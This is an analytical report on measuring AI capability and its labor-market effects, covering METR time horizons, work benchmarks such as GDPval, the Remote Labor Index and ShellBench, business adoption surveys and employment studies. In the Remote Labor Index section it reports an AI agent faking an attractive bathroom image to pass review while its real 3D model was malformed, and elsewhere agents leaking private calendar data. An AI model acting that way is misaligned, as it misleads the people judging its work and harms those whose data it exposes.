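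*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tests how much METR's results depend on its human task times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals cannot finish is harder than the successful times suggest.

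Under the formula, if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length affects the doubling time. Suppose the times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks. A horizon that appears to have grown from one hour to 16 has really grown from one to eight. That is three doublings instead of four, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.8. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people working on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the real growth faster than reported.

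### What the critics get right

Witkin thinks METR's chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because of the sample. For the 97 HCAST tasks, METR had 286 successful human attempts, about three per task, from engineers it found mostly through its staff's contacts. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. METR agrees that its times are probably too long, though it attributes this to its workers lacking the background an employee would have. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. These objections weaken claims such as "this model can do two days of a programmer's work". The reanalysis suggests that they weaken the trend much less, unless the bias is larger on long tasks, which is possible with hourly pay.

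Witkin also found signs that models had been trained on the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify, 11 contained tasks with public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks. Memorized solutions would inflate the horizon by an unknown amount. Memorization is a weaker explanation for steady growth over six years, though newer models may also memorize more of their training data.

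His strongest objection concerns realism. METR scored its original tasks for "messiness", using 16 ways in which real work differs from a clean test, and no model solved more than 30% of the messiest half. Those were the models of early 2025, but METR accepts that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of letting a program check it. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the chart's authors has replied to criticism of the method and stands by the central findings.

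Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human time is a flawed basis for comparing problems, though he praises the care METR took over them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post accompanying the original paper, reports, however, that human time strongly predicted which tasks models could do, and that models almost always succeeded on the shortest. This is a good reason to measure software tasks by human time, but it doesn't show that the measure works in other domains. Marcus gives the example of watching a new film and talking sensibly about the plot, which takes a person two hours but which a model with a 16-hour software horizon may not be able to do.

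After the Mythos Preview result, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. He also noted that the model had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level. He is right, so the 80% horizon is more useful when a suite is nearly saturated, because the model's 80% horizon of 3 hours is well inside the range of tasks that METR timed.

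Marcus also doubts that the doubling will continue, comparing it to a baby that doubles its weight in four months but does not keep doing so. METR replies that an exponential fits its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no slowdown. METR says it does not fit a curve that levels off because, as long as growth looks exponential, small changes in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. This supports extending the trend by a few doublings but leaves open when it will end.

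### Requests from real researchers

Naam compares the benchmark with what agents do inside AI companies. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's requests, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He extrapolates the benchmark horizons from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The results are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons from staff requests. For *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast progress, he finds a gap of more than 100 times. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work and that the gap is growing.

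The size of the gap depends partly on the extrapolation. Against the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos Preview, the gap is 12 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Google. This comparison understates the gap, since OpenAI's and Google's figures come from later models. But the larger numbers assume the five-point rule still holds above the level where METR could check it.

Naam's main finding does not depend on getting the upward adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools right. A logistic curve through OpenAI's October success rates (46% at the middle of the two-to-four-hour range and 35% at the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range) gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. If a tenth of all requests were impossible for any agent, the 80% horizon would rise to about 26 minutes. Even if a fifth were, which is a generous allowance, it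 would rise to about 44 minutes, less than three times the original estimate.

Oddly, though, his adjusted figure is no higher than this unadjusted one. The agents probably do worse on short requests than the curve predicts, because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures, and a 50% horizon much less so.

Differences in how each side measures human time could explain more of the gap. METR times people who are new to the problem, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and would need much less time for the same job. Naam mentions estimates that this difference could be as much as tenfold, which would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. Nobody has measured the difference on these tasks, and a threefold correction would leave gaps of about 11-fold and 14-fold.

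Naam's claim about growth holds at 80% success but not at 50%. The same two-point calculation with OpenAI's March success rates, 23% and 13%, gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, barely changed in seven months. The 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's rate on its benchmark. An estimate from two points is crude, and researchers changed what they delegated over the period. Still, the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI can do seems to be growing at roughly the benchmark's pace, while their reliability on short tasks improves slowly. After all these corrections, the gap between test and workplace horizons is probably still several-fold, but the evidence that it is widening fast is weak.

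### Horizons by domain

The table gives the most recent horizon for each domain. The Mythos Preview values are METR's, and OpenAI's 50% figure is the two-point estimate above.

| Domain | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR's timed tasks, which also include some machine learning and cyber tasks; Mythos Preview |
| AI research | About 2.2 hours at OpenAI | 16 minutes at OpenAI, 9 at Google | Real requests with estimated human times; not comparable with the software row |
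| Cyber | Too long for AISI's suite | Too long for AISI's suite | AISI's tasks of up to 12 hours; Mythos Preview solved all of the longest |
| Computer use | No comparable measure | No comparable measure | |
| Mathematics | No comparable measure | No comparable measure | |
| Other professional work | No comparable measure | No comparable measure | |

METR's follow-up work estimated horizons outside software and found similar exponential trends at different levels, but it predates the current models. The empty rows are also hard to fill for different reasons. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer, but the method also requires knowing how long a human takes to solve the problem, which is unavailable for unsolved problems. In most professional work, Lee points out, people can disagree about whether someone did the job well, so success is hard to define.

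Much office work on a computer consists of many short tasks, such as processing one invoice after another. Under METR's definition, a day of this is not a long task. A model with a ten-minute horizon could do all of this work if it almost never made mistakes. For such jobs, the success rate on short tasks matters most, and the standard horizon was not meant to measure it.

### The lag in months

Given horizons for two domains, the lag between them is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings that separate them:

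lag = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

If models can do 16-hour tasks in software and 4-hour tasks in, say, accounting, then accounting is two doublings behind. If task length doubles every four months, that is a lag of eight months. The lag is more meaningful than the ratio, because a fourfold gap sounds large but amounts to less than a year of progress.

The formula assumes that both domains grow at the same rate. If the software horizon keeps doubling every four months and the accounting horizon doubles every six, a year later they are 128 hours for software and 16 for accounting. Software was at 16 hours twelve months earlier, so the lag has grown from 8 months to 12. The arrival-together hypothesis predicts that the lag stays at a few months from one model to the next, while a growing lag favors research-and-cyber first.

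The length of tasks that models can complete seems to be growing at similar rates in software and cyber. AISI's doubling times for the two are close, so the lag between them should change slowly. The size of the lag is unknown because neither test suite has any tasks left that the best models fail.

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, which implies much longer lags for the rest of the economy. If horizons double every four months, a hundredfold difference is a lag of 27 months and a thousandfold difference is a lag of 40 months. METR has not measured this range, and some of the variation will be within occupations rather than between them. But if this expectation is even roughly right, AI would be able to do long software projects years before it could do comparable work in the weakest domains.

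Some work can be automated later than other work even when models are equally skilled at both, because it requires higher reliability. Researchers can discard failed runs and an attacker can often try again, but a company that sends the output straight to a customer may need a success rate of 95% or more. On the curve for Mythos Preview, task length falls from 16 hours at 50% success to 29 minutes at 95%, a factor of 33. At four months per doubling, closing that gap would take about 20 months. Models could therefore be ready for much of AI research and hacking more than a year and a half before they are ready for work of the same length where nobody checks the result.

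## Tests of paid work outside software and AI research

Almost all the evidence on task length comes from software, so it can't show how well AI does design, bookkeeping or legal work. Employment data can't show this either, because employers may be slow to use what AI can already do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, while firms and regulators adapted. Giving AI ordinary work and having someone judge the results tests its abilities directly.

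### GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's test of office work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose its occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, picking the digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. An occupation counted as digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

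Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes a professional seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation compared unlabeled AI and human deliverables. The blinding was imperfect because output from xAI's Grok occasionally identified the model by name.

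When GDPval launched in September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, a model equal to a professional would score above 50%. If graders call a share *t* of comparisons a tie, two equally good workers will each win or tie (1 + *t*)/2 of the time, which is 60% when 20% of comparisons are ties.

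The models behind the launch score are more than a year old, and some of their faults were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and a prompt telling it to check its files, along with better tools, raised its win rate by five percentage points. A harder problem for predicting workplace performance is that each request contains all the background the worker needs, while in a real job, finding out what the client wants is a good part of the work. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

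### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published a month after GDPval, reported that the best AI agent tested could complete 2.5% of real freelance projects. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and dropped those that require physical labor or whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimization. They then collected finished projects, mostly by buying them from freelancers, and kept 240 in 23 categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The original professionals had spent a median of 11.5 hours on a project and charged a median of $200.

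Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether the AI's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The highest score on the test, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs with the data company Scale AI, has risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put it at 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5. In the November 10 ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. That is 99 of the 240 projects, compared with six at launch. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

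The Center says the score doubles every three months. At that rate it would pass 100% in under four months, so growth has to slow soon.

Better models explain only part of the rise since launch. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's leaderboard page, lists a budget of $30 per project for the original agents. By July the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it found no more problems or the money ran out. The November agents had a similar time limit and a budget for each project, so the jump since July is probably due more to better models.

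The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time at launch, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly every project failed then. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and the evaluators initially spent only 11 minutes on a typical deliverable. Now that many projects pass, a new agreement figure for those that Fable 5.2 passed would be more informative than the old one.

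Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge would make the scores less accurate. The Center built one and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, when humans had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was malformed. Noticing this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, which current agents do badly.

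The July results also limit what time horizons can show outside software. Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that take humans longer, and if anything were slightly more likely to. The Center's examples include transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly but the models can't do, and digital art, which takes a person hours and a model minutes. GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects, so a weak downward trend could easily go undetected. But unless later results show one, nobody can express the lag between software and freelance work in months by comparing task lengths.

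### Office software and everyday errands

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests how well AI agents operate desktop software. Its 108 professional workflows combine several applications, specialized programs and realistic files, whereas its predecessor used mostly short, narrow tasks. People need a median of about 1.6 hours per workflow, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper about an agent system that its developers tried on the test.

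OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. Binary accuracy counts only the workflows that an agent finishes perfectly, while partial accuracy averages the credit it earns on each workflow. An agent that earned 90% of the credit on every workflow would have a binary accuracy of 0% and a partial accuracy of 90%. A partial score announced by a company can therefore look like a huge advance over a binary score in an earlier paper.

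Scores also depend on the tools an agent can use. The main official baselines typically use only the mouse, keyboard and screen, whereas the LongHorizon-Harness agents could also run commands. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports a large gap on another test, MacAgentBench, which has 676 tasks in Mac applications. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them on the first try inside a harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, but 39.2% with only screenshots and a mouse and keyboard. However, the harness came with ready-made recipes for common chores, and its advantage disappeared on tasks that had no recipe, so some of the apparent skill with computers was work that a person did in advance.

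*ShellBench* (November 2026) tests AI agents on personal errands, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest. These errands are unpaid, though many resemble an office assistant's work. Koc, Washikar and colleagues grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants by similarity and had developers turn common types of request into 100 tasks. Human reviewers checked every task. For each task, the agent gets a request of about 43 words and a folder with a median of 188 files, some of them out of date or misleading.

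GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of attempts, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9%. Attempts are graded against a written list of criteria rather than a person's work, and missing any one criterion fails the task. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts by the various models found the right place, but only 152 passed. The other attempts failed mostly because they didn't name the files they had relied on, which a human assistant might also have forgotten to do.

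GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the models being compared, judges 90 of the tasks. Annotators who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 94% of the criteria it had passed and 80% of those it had failed. Each task has seven or eight criteria, so if its errors were independent, annotators would reject more than a third of the runs it passed. The true share should be lower because the errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria. Its wrongful failures also lower scores, which offsets some of the effect of its wrongful passes. Narrow criteria leave less room for the mistakes that the Center's judge made, but the 62.5% figure could still be off by quite a few points.

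### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Koc and colleagues ran every task three times in each setup, which shows how consistently a model solves each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If it had the same 62.5% chance on every task, these figures would be about 95% and 24%. Instead, it passed about half the tasks every time, never passed a quarter, and had mixed results on the other quarter. The share of tasks with mixed results was nearly the same on MacAgentBench, where the best setup solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% every time.

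Retrying helps only on the quarter of tasks where results vary between attempts, and only if somebody can recognize the successful attempt. For work that goes out unchecked, such as automatic invoice payments, the relevant measure is closer to the share of tasks the agent passes every time. Even that share overstates reliability, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass it three times in a row 73% of the time.

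Safety failures reduce the usable share further. Across all models, about one in ten attempts that met every correctness criterion still broke a safety rule, for example by revealing a private calendar entry in an email. On a freight task, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Koc and colleagues caution that some safety criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete, but an employer would probably count most of these failures as bad work.

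### Why the scores disagree

In the autumn of 2025, AI came close to matching professionals on one test and failed 97% of the freelance projects in another. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed most of its ShellBench attempts and about a fifth of the freelance projects. The tests differ enough in design that these results could all be right.

| Test | Typical task | Who judges | What counts as success |
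|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One document, with full background | Professionals in the same occupation | As good as the professional's work, or better |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole project with many kinds of file | Three trained evaluators | A reasonable client would accept it |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A workflow across several desktop programs | A scoring program | The right final state, in full or in part |
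| ShellBench | A short personal request | Mostly an AI model | Every criterion met |

GDPval tasks mostly produce something a person reads, while many freelance projects produce something that has to work or fit together. Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI does best at sound effects, logos, reports and gathering data, and struggles with plans for buildings and 3D models whose files must match. Programming projects also often go wrong, so the difference in AI performance isn't simply between software and other work.

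Results also depend on what the judges are asked. A GDPval grader says whether one of two reports is better, even if both are mediocre, so an AI can win with a report that a client would have sent back. The freelance evaluators reject such work. They also know which deliverable is the professional's, and this may make them harsher on the AI's.

### Work that no test covers

GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data that Patwardhan and colleagues used, or about 5%. Workers in those 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, which is under 30% of the more than $10 trillion that US employers pay in wages. Up to 40% of the tasks in a qualifying occupation may be non-digital, so the tested part could be less than a fifth of all paid work. The rest includes many desk jobs that were left out only because too few people do them, and AI would probably do about as well at those as at the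 tested ones.

Other gaps are harder to fill by analogy. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work, communication between people and tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring and other work with clients, as well as team-based work such as project management. They acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the remote work they excluded. Some of their projects took a person over 100 hours, but the brief did not change. None of the four tests covers months of a job in which customers and prices change and an agent's early mistakes cause trouble later.

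Jacobs's *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* describes a small test of physical work that Andon Labs ran in 2025. Language models controlled a robot vacuum that had to find and deliver butter in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, and people completed 95%. The experiment tested planning but not fine motor control, which nurses and electricians need all day.

### Signs that ordinary work is catching up

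Odds (successes per failure) are better than percentages for comparing speeds of improvement, because percentages near zero or 100 move slowly for arithmetical reasons. OpenAI's models have results on both the company's own research tasks and freelance projects.

| Work by OpenAI's models | Earlier success rate | Later success rate | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | 2.9 times |
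| Research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | 3.6 times |
| Remote Labor Index | 6.3% (GPT-5.5) | 20.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | 3.9 times |

GPT-5.5 came out in the spring and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the odds of success on freelance work grew at least as fast as those on research. So few freelance projects passed that the true growth in those odds could be anywhere from about 2 to 7 times, and OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated over the period, but this is still evidence against a widening gap between research and other digital work. The cyber results look different, because GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run that finished, while a client would have turned down four in five of its freelance projects.

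If broad capability is catching up, scores on the Remote Labor Index should keep rising with tools and budgets held fixed, and the gains should extend to building plans and 3D models as well as logos and reports. Models from other companies should close the gap with Fable 5.2, whose score is nearly twice that of any rival. On tests like ShellBench, the share of tasks a model completes on every attempt should approach the share it completes at least once, and GDPval scores should stay about as high when the request is vague. If scores rise only on self-contained documents while research agents take on longer and vaguer projects, research is pulling ahead.

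Even perfect scores on all four tests would not show whether AI could do most paid work, because most of it involves physical tasks, relationships or long-term responsibility that no comparable test yet covers.

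## Business adoption and employment by occupation

Before an AI model that scores well on a test of paid work affects employment, an employer usually has to buy a tool built on it, connect the tool to its own files and find work for it to do. The employer may later decide that it needs fewer people, and may then wait for staff to leave instead of laying anyone off. Each step can take months or years, so employment data reflect last year's AI more than today's. But employers who expect AI to do the work soon may cut hiring before they install anything, as Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, notes in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026).

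Employment in an occupation can fall slowly even when employers cut hiring sharply. If a fifth of workers leave each year and employers replace only three quarters of them, employment falls by 5% a year without layoffs. The youngest workers are affected first, because nobody stays in the 22–25 age group for more than four years, so new hires soon make up nearly all of it. Because most workers in their forties already have jobs, a hiring cut that ignored age would show up mainly among the young, and the pattern would not prove that AI is worse at senior work.

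### The Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official measure of business AI use in the US. Its results come out every two weeks and represent all US businesses with employees, except farms (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025). Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked whether a business used AI in any of its functions. Before that, it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which left out uses such as advertising.

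EIG, a think tank, reports that the share of firms answering yes to the old question rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Two months later, the new question gave 17.3%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording, which let firms report AI use in marketing, administration and finance. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not make them comparable with the new ones, because the ratio between the two answers surely differs between law firms and factories, and it may change as AI spreads from one function to another.

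*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that on the new question, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and 22% expected to use it within six months. Actual use ranged from 17% to 20% between December and May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so firms may have been slightly too optimistic. A Federal Reserve note (2026) found that firms' plans had been accurate in the first half of 2025. Stated plans therefore seem to predict AI use fairly well, but only about six months ahead.

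It is hard to say whether adoption is speeding up. The new series stayed within a three-point range from December to May, too little movement over too short a time to compare with the old series' growth of about 3 points a year. Comparing growth rates under a single survey wording is safer. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the old series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. He treats the result as exploratory because he chose the break date from the same data.

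### Large firms, workers and tasks

The Census Bureau's 18% figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighted by employment, it is 32%. According to the Census Bureau, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, and use did not grow significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and May. An accurate survey of only large firms would therefore report about twice the national rate. By early August, the share of firms using AI ranged from about a fifth of the smallest to more than a third of the largest, according to Poleg.

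Thirty-two percent of workers are at a firm that uses AI, but a firm counts even if only one person in marketing uses it. Surveys of workers give higher numbers, approaching 50%, partly because some employees use chatbots without telling their employer. Neither figure measures how much work AI does. In the Census Bureau's supplement, 66% of the firms using AI said they used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

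AI companies can see which tasks people use their products for. Anthropic's Economic Index, which is separate from its index of automation in its own research, matches Claude conversations to task descriptions in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It also distinguishes "automative" use, where the model does the task, from "augmentative" use, where the person and the model work on it together. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that occupations in the group with the most automative use average 0.73% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.05% in the lowest group.

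These are shares of one company's traffic, so an occupation's share can fall while its use of AI rises. A question about a contract may also come from a tenant instead of a lawyer. The March 2025 release covered only Anthropic's consumer app, and later ones added use through other companies' software, so the index has a problem similar to the Census Bureau's. It is still the better source on which tasks people give to AI, while the Census survey is better on how many employers use it. Neither source measures the share of, say, an accountant's working week that AI now does.

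### How occupations get exposure scores

Most employment studies rank occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. The most widely used score comes from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Raters, in one version GPT-4, assess each of an occupation's O*NET tasks. A task counts as 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes at the same quality, and as 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so. An occupation with 20 tasks, 6 in the first category and 8 in the second, has a score of (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20, or 0.5.

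The score does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, and it does not rise as models improve. It also tends to be higher for well-paid office work, so anything else that happened to office workers after 2022 will look like an effect of AI. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) uses its own scale from 0 to 3.5, on which construction laborers score 0.70, bank tellers 1.64, accountants 3.09 and software developers 3.10.

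Researchers then compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations, and the results depend heavily on the starting date. Pew compared 2017–19 with 2023–26 and found that each additional point of exposure was associated with 6.3% more employment growth for men and almost no more for women, so exposed occupations did as well as others or better. Studies that start in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, begin after a boom in office hiring and find less favorable results for exposed occupations.

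### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sort the employees' occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Payroll records show actual employment by age and job title, with far larger samples than government surveys.

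The study found no widespread displacement. Employment across all ages grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22–25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

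The gap came from less hiring, while departures fell. It was larger in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks than in those where they use it for assistance. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment fell 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* describes an increase from 13% the year before, but the 13% was calculated differently. Calculated the same way as the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

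The 19% figure overstates how many jobs young people have lost. A graduate who can't find office work and takes a warehouse job lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other, so the calculation counts the move twice. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, though it grew in every older group.

Critics proposed other causes as soon as the first version appeared. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for each one and comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. The table shows the gap in employment growth between these two groups for workers aged 22–25, in percentage points, for firms the researchers could follow since 2018 and since 2021.

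| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain very little of the gap, which kept widening long after they peaked. Education explains at least half. Adjusting for education may remove part of the real effect, because language models are good at what people learn from textbooks. But if something else has hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is the right one. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval in the longer sample runs from about −19 to +3, which is compatible with the full effect or none.

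A second problem is that national data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better than others in the national data. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to small firms outside the sample.

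### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) present the most serious challenge in *The Broken Ladder*, arguing that employers hire fewer beginners because remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and train. Remote work spread through the same occupations that score high on AI exposure (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that measures only one will attribute the effects of both to it.

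Lambert and Schindler analyse 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, a two-standard-deviation difference between occupations in either AI exposure or remote-work exposure predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are in the same model, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

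When two variables are this closely related, an analysis tends to attribute the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations and concluded that only implausibly large random errors in the AI score could produce their result. But the errors may not be random. Their main remote-work measure tracks what employers do, based on how often job advertisements offer remote or hybrid work, while the AI score is a guess about what a language model could do. Their data also end in 2025, before most of the recent improvement in agents.

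Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI-exposed young workers also fell behind in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's method on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data sets. One side uses payrolls and the other uses online résumés and job advertisements, and neither is a random sample of employers.

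The junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as the economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. This timing favors remote work as the original cause. Deming suggests that remote work put routine office tasks into a form machines could read, and that AI then made use of this. If he is right, remote work and AI are stages of one process, and there may be no useful answer to how much of the decline each caused.

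In another study, described by Temple University (2026), Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI.

### Graduates and white-collar jobs

Summer 2026 was a good test of AI's effect on recent graduates' employment, because that year's class was the first to look for work after agents had become common in offices. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey through August. They compared June to August with the same months in earlier years, because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't searching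 added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

Unemployment is a limited measure, though, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a coffee shop still counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, looked at college majors instead. Graduates from the most AI-exposed majors initially had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. The two studies can both be right if exposed graduates mostly find work, but worse work than they would have found before.

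The Budget Lab at Yale tracks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. According to Brookings, its first analysis, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, found the labor market broadly stable. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes more recent data from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US. The report found that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That leaves about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict.

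The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million shortfall is an estimate that assumes an old trend would have continued. The report names higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Employers cited AI in 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*. Even if AI caused all of them, they would account for less than a tenth of the shortfall.

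Evidence on pay is mixed. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used Anthropic's data and found that real wages grew 6.7 points more slowly in exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. But only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026), so a few unusual ones could account for the result. In contrast, the job site Indeed found that advertised pay was 2.4% higher for exposed jobs after adjusting for job title and seniority. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay.

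### Software jobs and the spread across occupations

A decline in a broad category can come from a single occupation. Suppose software developers make up a fifth of young workers in exposed occupations. If their number halved while employment in every other occupation stayed the same, employment in the whole category would fall by 10%, about the decline in the payroll data. The entire loss would be in entry-level programming, though headlines would describe it as a loss of AI-exposed jobs. That would be evidence that AI is ahead in software, as the research-and-cyber-first hypothesis predicts, but almost no evidence of economy-wide automation.

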